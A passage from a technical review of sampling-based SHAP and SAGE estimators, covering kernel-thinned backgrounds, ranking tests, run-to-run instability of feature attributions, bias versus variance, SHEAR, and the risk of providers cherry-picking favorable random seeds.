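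The standard deviation falls by 53 percent on *heloc* and 73 percent on *gaussian*. Part of this follows from the lower error. If a method halved every error in every run, the standard deviation of its MAE would also halve. Scaling *heloc*'s deviation of 15 in proportion to the MAE gives 9.2, and the measured value is 7, so the lower error accounts for most of the drop. On *gaussian*, scaling gives 14.5 and the measured value is again 7. Kernel thinning seems to have reduced the deviation there by more than the lower error explains, perhaps by avoiding the occasional very bad sample.

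MCML's *Compress Then Explain* (2025), a summary from the Munich Center for Machine Learning, where two members of the team work, reports gains of 20 to 45 percent in accuracy and about 50 percent in consistency on the five datasets. The rows above fit those figures. The gain depends on the estimator as well as the data, and the weakest result is for Permutation SHAP on *adult*. A better background helps less when more of the error comes from sampling coalitions.

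Some of the study's illustrations show much larger gains. On *compas*, the MAE of Permutation SHAP falls 86 percent, from 0.0227 to 0.0032, and that of Kernel SAGE falls 78 percent, from 0.0050 to 0.0011. On *heloc*, the MAE of Permutation SHAP falls from 0.0087 to 0.0053. Each of these results compares one random sample with one thinned sample. Because the MAE varies so much between random samples, the means over 33 repeats are a better guide to what a user should expect.

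Baniecki and colleagues also measured how many of the most important features each estimate identified correctly, using the top five on most datasets and the top three on *compas*. Kernel thinning improved this precision too, so its corrections were sometimes large enough to change which features made the list.

### How many rows the method saves

Baniecki and colleagues report that kernel thinning often matches the error of random sampling with a half to a third of the rows, and therefore of the model evaluations.

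The errors in the table support roughly this saving. The error from a random background is proportional to one over the square root of its size, so cutting the MAE from 67 to 41 would take (67/41)² = 2.7 times as many random rows. The five comparisons give factors from 1.6 to 3.2. This calculation assumes that all of the error comes from the background. If some comes from sampling coalitions, extra rows cannot reduce that part, and random sampling would need even more rows to reach the same error. In the invented example with totals of 13 and 5, the calculation gives 2.6, but matching the thinned background would take nine times as many random rows.

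For Expected Gradients, the study compares kernel thinning with random samples of increasing size. On a dataset of satellite images with 1,608 validation rows, for instance, the random samples range from 32 to 128 rows. On all 18 datasets, kernel thinning reached the same error as random sampling with fewer rows.

The saving is worthwhile because explanation takes much longer than compression. Kernel SHAP took 30 minutes on about 9,000 inputs with 128 background rows, and about 60 times as long with the full reference. If the time grows in proportion to the number of background rows, matching the thinned sample with random rows would add 30 to 60 minutes, while thinning takes about a second.

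### Two critical difference diagrams

Average errors cannot summarize all 48 OpenML datasets because the errors differ too much in scale. For Feature Effects, the MAE with a random sample is 49,766 in an example on Miami house prices and 0.0032 in one on the stability of an electrical grid. Baniecki and colleagues therefore rank the methods in two critical difference diagrams, one by the MAE averaged over repeats and the other by the standard deviation of the MAE over repeats. Both diagrams combine results from six estimators and 48 dataset-model pairs.

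Averaging over repeats first keeps the 33 runs from counting as separate datasets, but the scores in the MAE diagram are more precise than those in the deviation diagram. With 33 repeats and an error that varies as much as *heloc*'s does, the mean MAE has a relative standard error of about 4 percent. A standard deviation calculated from 33 roughly normal results has a relative standard error of about 12 percent. If one method is a random sample with twice the usual number of rows and another is a random sample with three times as many, the larger sample should have an MAE and a deviation about 18 percent lower. Noise would almost never reverse their order by mean MAE but would reverse their order by deviation about one time in eight. Such reversals pull average ranks together, so small gaps in the deviation diagram are harder to interpret.

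That diagram is also only partly independent evidence, because the deviation tends to fall when the error does. It concerns the deviation of the error, not of the attributions.

The diagrams' caption concludes that compression often matches the error of random samples two to three times as large and gives more stable estimates. Ranks can support the first claim only if the competitors include larger random samples, and even then they don't show how many rows compression saves on a particular dataset. For example, a thinned sample could be ranked against random samples with one, two, three and four times as many rows. If it is always as accurate as a random sample 2.5 times its size, it ranks third on every dataset. If it matches a random sample 1.2 times its size on half of the datasets and 3.2 times its size on the other half, it ranks fourth and second, so its average rank is also 3, even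 though users with the first kind of dataset would save few rows.

Adding random samples of intermediate size to the comparison would also widen the gap in rank between the ordinary random sample and the thinned one. Error ratios avoid this problem. Random sampling has 3.5 times the error of kernel thinning in the house price example and 4.6 times in the electrical grid example, for a geometric mean of about 4.

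The caption does not name the test used to draw the bars, and the term "critical difference diagram" does not identify it either. For example, *plot_critical_difference*, a drawing function in the Python time series toolkit aeon, has used the Nemenyi test by default in one release and Holm's correction in another. The documentation for the release that defaults to Holm still lists the Nemenyi test among the steps. The same average ranks can have two bars under one test and none under another, as in the comparison of Kernel SHAP and Leverage SHAP.

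### Using one dataset under several estimators

A block in the Friedman test is one set of results used to rank all the methods against each other. The study uses Expected Gradients only for the 18 neural networks and the other five estimators only for the 30 XGBoost models. If each combination of estimator and dataset counts as one block, there are 5 × 30 + 18 = 168 blocks, fewer than the 6 × 48 = 288 that would come from running all six estimators on all 48 datasets. Counting the two versions of SAGE that also compress the foreground would raise the number to 228.

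The test assumes that blocks are independent, but combinations that share a dataset are not, because they use the same rows and the same model. If kernel thinning represents a dataset badly, all five estimators that use it will probably do worse. Baniecki and colleagues mention that categorical features can be difficult for compression algorithms, which is one possible cause. A poor encoding of such a feature could worsen kernel thinning's rank in five blocks, and the test would treat those ranks as five separate pieces of evidence.

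How much this matters depends on the correlation $\rho$ between results from the same dataset. The 168 blocks have the same precision as

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{168^2}{150\,(1+4\rho)+18}$$

independent ones. The 150 is the number of blocks for XGBoost models, and the factor $1+4\rho$ reflects that each of these blocks shares its dataset with four others. The table shows what this does to the critical difference in a comparison of three methods, such as random sampling, clustering and kernel thinning:

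| Correlation within a dataset | Effective number of blocks | Critical difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 168 | 0.26 |
| 0.2 | 98 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 60 | 0.43 |
| 1 | 37 | 0.55 |

With perfect correlation, the effective number of blocks falls below 48 because each XGBoost dataset still has five times the weight of each neural-network dataset. The study does not report the correlation, but it is unlikely to be close to zero. At a correlation of 0.5, the critical difference should be about two-thirds larger than the formula gives for 168 blocks.

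This kind of dependence probably does not change the main finding that kernel thinning beats a random sample of the same size. If kernel thinning wins in nearly every block, the gap is close to one rank or more, well above even 0.55. Dependence is more likely to affect the comparisons with larger random samples because those gaps should be smaller.

The simplest remedy is to average each method's ranks over the estimators for a dataset, so that every dataset counts once and $N$ is 48. Another is to draw a separate diagram for each estimator. The critical difference for three methods would then be 0.60 for each of the five estimators with 30 datasets and 0.78 for Expected Gradients, which has 18. Unlike a pooled rank, separate diagrams would also show whether the gain for SHAP and SAGE is as consistent as the gain for Feature Effects.

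A diagram is hardly necessary for Feature Effects, because kernel thinning improved the estimates on all 30 datasets. If it were no better than random sampling, the probability of one method doing better on all 30 would be about 2 in a billion under a sign test. The test counts each dataset only once. Some of the datasets are related, since at least four concern house prices, but even ten independent datasets with the same outcome would give a p-value of 0.002.

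## Explanations that change between runs: what stability adds to accuracy

MAE and its deviation require reference values, which SHAP users rarely have. But users can rerun the program and see whether the explanation changes. Hwang and colleagues explained more than 18,000 predictions five times each and counted how often the most important features changed.

### Five runs per prediction

The predictions come from four tabular datasets. German Credit (16 features) and Diabetes (8 features) have fewer than 1,000 rows each. ACS Income (8 features) and Give Me Some Credit (10 features, used to predict serious loan delinquency) have about 45,000 each. On every dataset, Hwang and colleagues trained a decision tree, a random forest, an XGBoost model, a small neural network and FT-Transformer, a transformer for tabular data.

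One random seed controls model training, and another controls the choice of 100 background rows. The study varies one seed at a time. It also compares four ways of choosing the rows: at random, by k-means clustering, in equal numbers from five ranges of the model's predictions, and by the kernel thinning used in compress then explain.

Five runs form ten pairs, and three measures describe how much the two explanations in a pair differ. The first is the ordinary (Euclidean) distance between the two lists of attributions. The second compares the sets of the three most important features, and the third compares the full rankings, with more weight on the top. These are the results for FT-Transformer with Kernel SHAP and random background rows:

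| Dataset | Pairs with different top-three sets | Pairs with different top features | Predictions whose top feature changes at least once in five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 28% | 4.4% | 8.1% |
| Diabetes | 30% | 5.9% | 11.4% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 49% | 42.9% | 67.7% |

On ACS Income, 24 percent of pairs have different top-three sets. FT-Transformer has the highest share of such pairs on all four datasets, so the other models are more stable than the table suggests.

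Kernel thinning lowers the share of pairs with different top features from 42.9 to 32.0 percent on Give Me Some Credit. On German Credit and Diabetes, the share is slightly higher with thinning (4.9 and 7.3 percent), but those test sets contain only 198 and 79 predictions.

Hwang and colleagues emphasize that Euclidean distance does not reveal this instability. They calculate the percentage of pairs that differ by more than a threshold derived from randomly generated explanations, and for distance it rounds to 0 for every dataset and model. Much of this contrast comes from the thresholds, though. On Give Me Some Credit, their formula gives a distance threshold of about 0.125, while explanations from random backgrounds are on average only 0.006 to 0.010 away from the full-background reference. The threshold for top-three sets is so low that replacing a single feature exceeds it. The percentages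 in the table are therefore frequencies of change, and they are informative without any threshold.

Changing the training seed generally altered the explanations more than changing the background did on the two small datasets, but less on the two large ones. A retrained model may use the features differently, so changes in the explanations after retraining are not estimation errors.

How stable a model looks also depends on the measure. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) compares global SHAP rankings of 47 features over 190 pairs of training seeds. A linear model has the most stable full ranking, with an average rank correlation of 0.92, compared with 0.76 to 0.79 for two tree ensembles. But the tree ensembles have the most stable top-five sets. Their many features with almost no importance change order from run to run, which lowers the correlation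 but hardly matters to a reader.

### Why small changes reorder the features

Suppose the exact values of two features differ by $g$, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation $s$. A run puts the two features in the wrong order with probability $\Phi(-g/(s\sqrt2))$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If $g=s$, this probability is 24 percent, and two runs order them differently 36 percent of the time. If $g=4s$, the probability is 0.2 percent. Even a small error can therefore change the ranking if the exact values are close enough.

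Hwang and colleagues suggest that this happens on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, where several features have small attributions. It would also explain why the explanations of confident predictions on that dataset are sometimes less stable than those of borderline ones.

Using more background rows makes the top-three sets more stable. On Give Me Some Credit, the share of pairs with different sets falls from 49 to 19 percent with 1,600 random rows instead of 100. On Diabetes, the share rounds to zero when every run uses all the training rows, because Kernel SHAP also evaluates every coalition there. On German Credit, 9 to 13 percent of pairs still differ with the full background when the models are neural networks. Since every run then uses the same rows, the remaining differences presumably come from sampling coalitions.

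The study's main illustration is a German Credit applicant whom FT-Transformer classifies as a bad risk with a probability of 0.94. Five runs gave these results:

| Feature | Median attribution | Range | Ranks | Runs in the top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | 0.055 | 0.028 to 0.065 | 1 to 4 | 3 |
| Checking account | 0.050 | 0.025 to 0.065 | 1 to 5 | 3 |
| Credit amount | 0.042 | 0.018 to 0.088 | 1 to 6 | 3 |
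| Credit history | 0.038 | 0.005 to 0.047 | 3 to 11 | 3 |
| Duration | 0.020 | 0.015 to 0.070 | 2 to 5 | 2 |
| Existing credits | 0.004 | 0.004 to 0.084 | 2 to 11 | 1 |

No two runs have the same top three. An applicant who received only one of these explanations might work on the wrong problem before applying again. But this is an extreme case. For the median applicant in the dataset, three features appear in the top three in at least four of the five runs.

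Global rankings can be much more stable because they average over many predictions. *$\phi$-Table* (2025) compares SHAP rankings from 50, 100 and 300 rows with a reference ranking from up to 600 rows and finds them stable even at the smaller sizes.

### Clustered backgrounds: stable, but with a different target

Of the four ways of choosing background rows, k-means clustering gives by far the most consistent explanations. It replaces the data with 100 cluster centers, which Kernel SHAP weights by cluster size. But the resulting explanations can differ greatly from those computed with the full training data.

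A single absent feature shows why. Suppose its background values are 0, 1, 2, 8, 9 and 10, and the model returns the feature's square. The average output is 41.7. If the background is summarized by two clusters with centers at 1 and 9, every run that finds these centers returns 41. This is too low by 0.7, the variance within the clusters, which the centers leave out. A random pair of rows gives an estimate anywhere from 0.5 to 90.5, but these estimates average to the correct value.

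Clustering is much the better choice for a single run of this example. On Give Me Some Credit, it was the worse one. With k-means, the average distance from the full-background reference was 0.026 to 0.051, depending on the model, which is roughly three to eight times the distance with random rows. For the decision tree, the top-three set differed from the reference set in 89 percent of comparisons with k-means, 16 percent with kernel thinning and 6 percent with random rows. (The tree gives the cleanest comparison, because the sampled and reference runs for some neural networks explained slightly different outputs.)

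Hwang and colleagues point out that clustering changes the value function, so part of this gap is not estimation error. But someone who clusters the data only to save time presumably still wants the values for the full data. For them, the gap is a bias that they could not detect by repeating the runs, however many times they did so.

### What rerunning can fix

Let $\mu$ be the mean of an estimate $\hat\phi$ over many runs and $\sigma^2$ its variance. The error $\hat\phi-\phi$ is the sum of $\hat\phi-\mu$, which varies between runs, and $\mu-\phi$, which does not. Squaring the sum produces a cross term that averages to zero, so

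$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\hat\phi-\phi)^2\bigr]=(\mu-\phi)^2+\sigma^2.$$

The expected squared error is the squared bias plus the variance. Averaging $R$ independent runs divides the variance by $R$ and leaves the bias unchanged:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\bar\phi_R-\phi)^2\bigr]=(\mu-\phi)^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{R}.$$

Take an estimator A with a bias of 1 and a standard deviation of 3, and an estimator B with a bias of 2 and a standard deviation of 1:

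| Runs averaged | Squared error of A | Squared error of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 4.0 | 4.3 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 4.1 |
| 100 | 1.1 | 4.0 |

B is better for a user who runs the estimator once, but A is better for one who can run it three times. A benchmark that reports only single-run error would rank B above A for both users. The deviation of the attributions across runs shows how much of the error more runs could remove. If several runs agree closely, more runs will not improve the answer, even if it is wrong.

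Rerunning SHAP with fresh background rows is closely related to using a larger background. When an estimator evaluates every coalition, as Kernel SHAP does on Give Me Some Credit, averaging five runs with 100 rows each gives the same result as one run with all 500 rows. Both approaches take about the same computation, but the separate runs also show how much the result varies.

Covert and Lee (2020) measured the bias and variance of Kernel SHAP in *Improving KernelSHAP*. The standard version may be biased because it fits a regression to a random sample of coalitions, so they derived a version that is provably unbiased. They ran both versions 100 times on each of 100 census predictions, with 256 sampled coalitions per run, and compared the results with a much longer run. The standard version had an average variance of 0.0007 and a squared bias that rounded to zero. The unbiased version had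 a variance of 0.0208, about 30 times as high, so using it in this setting would make the explanations much worse.

The measured squared bias of the unbiased version was 0.0002, although its true bias is zero. By the second formula, the mean of 100 runs still has a variance of 0.0208/100, or 0.0002, which is measured as squared bias. The same calculation reproduces the measured values on the other two datasets, 0.0001 and 0.0026. With only five runs, the mean would still have a fifth of the variance of a single run, so a moderate bias would be undetectable even if the exact values were known.

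The variance can be estimated from one long run instead of complete reruns. Covert and Lee divide the run's sampled coalitions into batches, compute a separate estimate from each batch, and scale the variance between batches down to match the full sample size. This works because the variance of Kernel SHAP is roughly inversely proportional to the number of coalitions. The result includes only the variance from coalition sampling, so it will be too low if the choice of background rows also affects the estimates.

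Users who need only the most important features can stop sampling once the ranking of those features is settled. Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, test whether the top $K$ features are the right ones, and if necessary in the right order, with a chosen error rate such as 10 percent. Their algorithms keep sampling until the test succeeds. Repeating an ordinary test after every batch would produce too many false confirmations, so one of the algorithms uses a test designed for continuous checking. The number of samples needed grows with $(s/g)^2$, so halving the gap $g$ between two features quadruples it, and exact ties can never be settled. The method assumes unbiased estimates, so with clustered backgrounds it could confirm a ranking that is wrong for the full data.

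### When the deviation of the error is informative

Benchmarks with reference values often report the deviation of the error instead of the deviation of the attributions. For unbiased estimators, this adds little to the MAE. If a single error is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation $s$, then its absolute value has

$$\text{mean}=s\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx0.80s,\qquad \text{standard deviation}=s\sqrt{1-2/\pi}\approx0.60s.$$

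Both are proportional to $s$, so they rank estimators in the same order. Averaging over $d$ features with independent errors of the same size divides the deviation by $\sqrt d$ but does not change the order. The stability ranking therefore repeats the accuracy ranking, so a lower deviation adds little evidence when the MAE is also lower, as with kernel thinning on *heloc*.

The standard deviation of the absolute error can be a misleading measure of stability when an estimator is biased. Suppose two estimators both produce attributions with a standard deviation of 1, but one is unbiased and the other is too high by 3 on average. The unbiased estimator's error often changes sign, and taking absolute values makes the negative errors positive, which reduces the standard deviation to 0.60. The biased estimator's error is almost always positive, so its standard deviation stays at 1.00. The unbiased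 estimator therefore looks 40 percent more stable, although both estimators' attributions vary equally.

The earlier program that drew from only four orders is the extreme case, because its error changed sign between runs but stayed the same size. Background sampling can have the same effect. Suppose a program evaluates every coalition but uses one of two fixed halves of the background data, chosen at random in each run. One half might give two features the values 6 and 3, and the other half might give them 4 and 5, while the full data gives 5 and 4. The MAE is 1 in every run, but the feature ranked first changes whenever the program switches halves.

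### SHEAR and the missing random start

A deterministic estimator, like the earlier program that always used the same order, gives the same result on every run, even if that result is wrong. This matters for interpreting the results of SHEAR, a method for neural networks. *Accelerating Shapley Explanation via Contributive Cooperator Selection* (Wang, Chuang and colleagues, 2022) compared SHEAR with five sampling estimators on three datasets. SHEAR had the lowest error against exact values and the lowest standard deviation of that error. Wang and colleagues attribute the low deviation to a greedy search "without random initialization".

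For each feature, SHEAR uses gradients to find the few other features that interact with it most, then evaluates every coalition of these partners. In the three-feature game from the beginning, where the single features have values of 6, 3 and 0, suppose each feature may have one partner. Features 1 and 3 each interact only with feature 2, so feature 2 is their partner. Feature 2 interacts equally with both, so let its partner be feature 1. Feature 2 adds 3 on its own and 6 after feature 1, so its estimate is the average, 4.5. The estimates are (7.5, 4.5, 1.5) in every run, while the exact values are (7.5, 6, 1.5). The deviation across runs is zero, but the estimate for feature 2 is always 1.5 too low because it leaves out the interaction with feature 3.

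SHEAR corrects for this by adding a random selection of the remaining features to half of the coalitions and the opposite selection to the other half. If feature 3 is absent when feature 2 comes first and present when feature 2 joins feature 1, the contributions are 3 and 9, which average 6. With the opposite selection, both contributions are 6, so the estimate is exact in either case.

SHEAR therefore has a random component. On the census data, which have 13 features, a budget of 16 evaluations per feature allows three partners, so nine other features still enter at random. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, removing this step made the explanations less accurate. The missing random start can explain only part of the low deviation. The low error probably explains another part, since error and deviation tend to fall together.

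It is also unclear whether the reported deviations measure stability between runs. The main text describes them as deviations over "multiple rounds", but the appendix computes each metric for every test input and reports the mean and standard deviation, which would mix differences between inputs with differences between runs. There is a separate doubt about the reference values for Criteo, one of the three datasets. This advertising dataset has at least 38 features, so the brute-force calculation the paper describes would involve about 275 billion coalitions for each input.

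### Choosing a favorable seed

When explanations change between runs, the provider can choose which one to publish. Suppose a lender prefers not to mention a feature that appears in the top three in 80 percent of runs. The chance that at least one of ten seeds leaves it out is $1-0.8^{10}$, or 89 percent. The lender can then publish that explanation with its seed, and anyone who repeats the calculation will get the same result.

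*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) analyzes this problem for counterfactual explanations. It treats each seed as a separate procedure with its own admissible explanation. An auditor who reproduces the published explanation learns that the stated procedure can generate it, but not whether the provider tried other seeds and withheld the results. The argument applies equally to SHAP. Analysts have similar freedom in choosing a model, and *X Hacking* (2024) describes how they could search among individually defensible models for one with the desired SHAP values.

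Averaging makes it much harder to find a favorable seed. If the feature has one close rival for third place and the errors are normal, averaging 25 independent runs reduces the share of explanations that omit it from 20 percent to about 1 in 75,000. Another safeguard is to let the auditor choose the seed, or to fix it by a rule before anyone sees the explanation. Hinns and colleagues likewise favor standard procedures and constraints over trying to detect selection afterward.

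### What authors should disclose

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use additive attributions. The first three items cover the question: the model and the output to explain, what counts as a feature, and the baseline or background data. The next four cover the method: the value function, how the estimator samples coalitions, which axioms it satisfies, and its approximation error. The last three cover the evidence: sanity checks, measures of faithfulness and stability, and known failure modes.

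The item on approximation error is the most relevant to repeated runs. It lists the details to report: the number of samples, the random seeds, variance estimates and convergence diagnostics "where feasible". The item on stability is mostly about sensitivity to changes in the input. Its first example, max-sensitivity, measures how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. A deterministic estimator can score badly on it, and a good score does not mean two runs on the same input will agree.

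The checklist has no question about how many seeds the authors tried, how they chose the one they report, or how often the ranking changed. A table like the one for the German Credit applicant, with the range, ranks and top-three frequency of each feature, would supply the last of these. The computing time depends on how many predictions are explained. A single run over all 9,000 test predictions of Give Me Some Credit took Hwang and colleagues about 24 hours on one graphics processor, so five runs would take about five days. At that rate, one disputed decision takes about ten seconds per run, and five runs would take less than a minute.

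Sarpong and Commey offer the checklist as a proposal, not an agreed standard, and illustrate it with TreeSHAP on a credit-risk model. The background is 1,000 samples from the training distribution, and the entry for approximation error reads "exact computation; no sampling error". If those 1,000 rows represent a larger training set, the entry should also include the variance in attributions between draws of the background sample.
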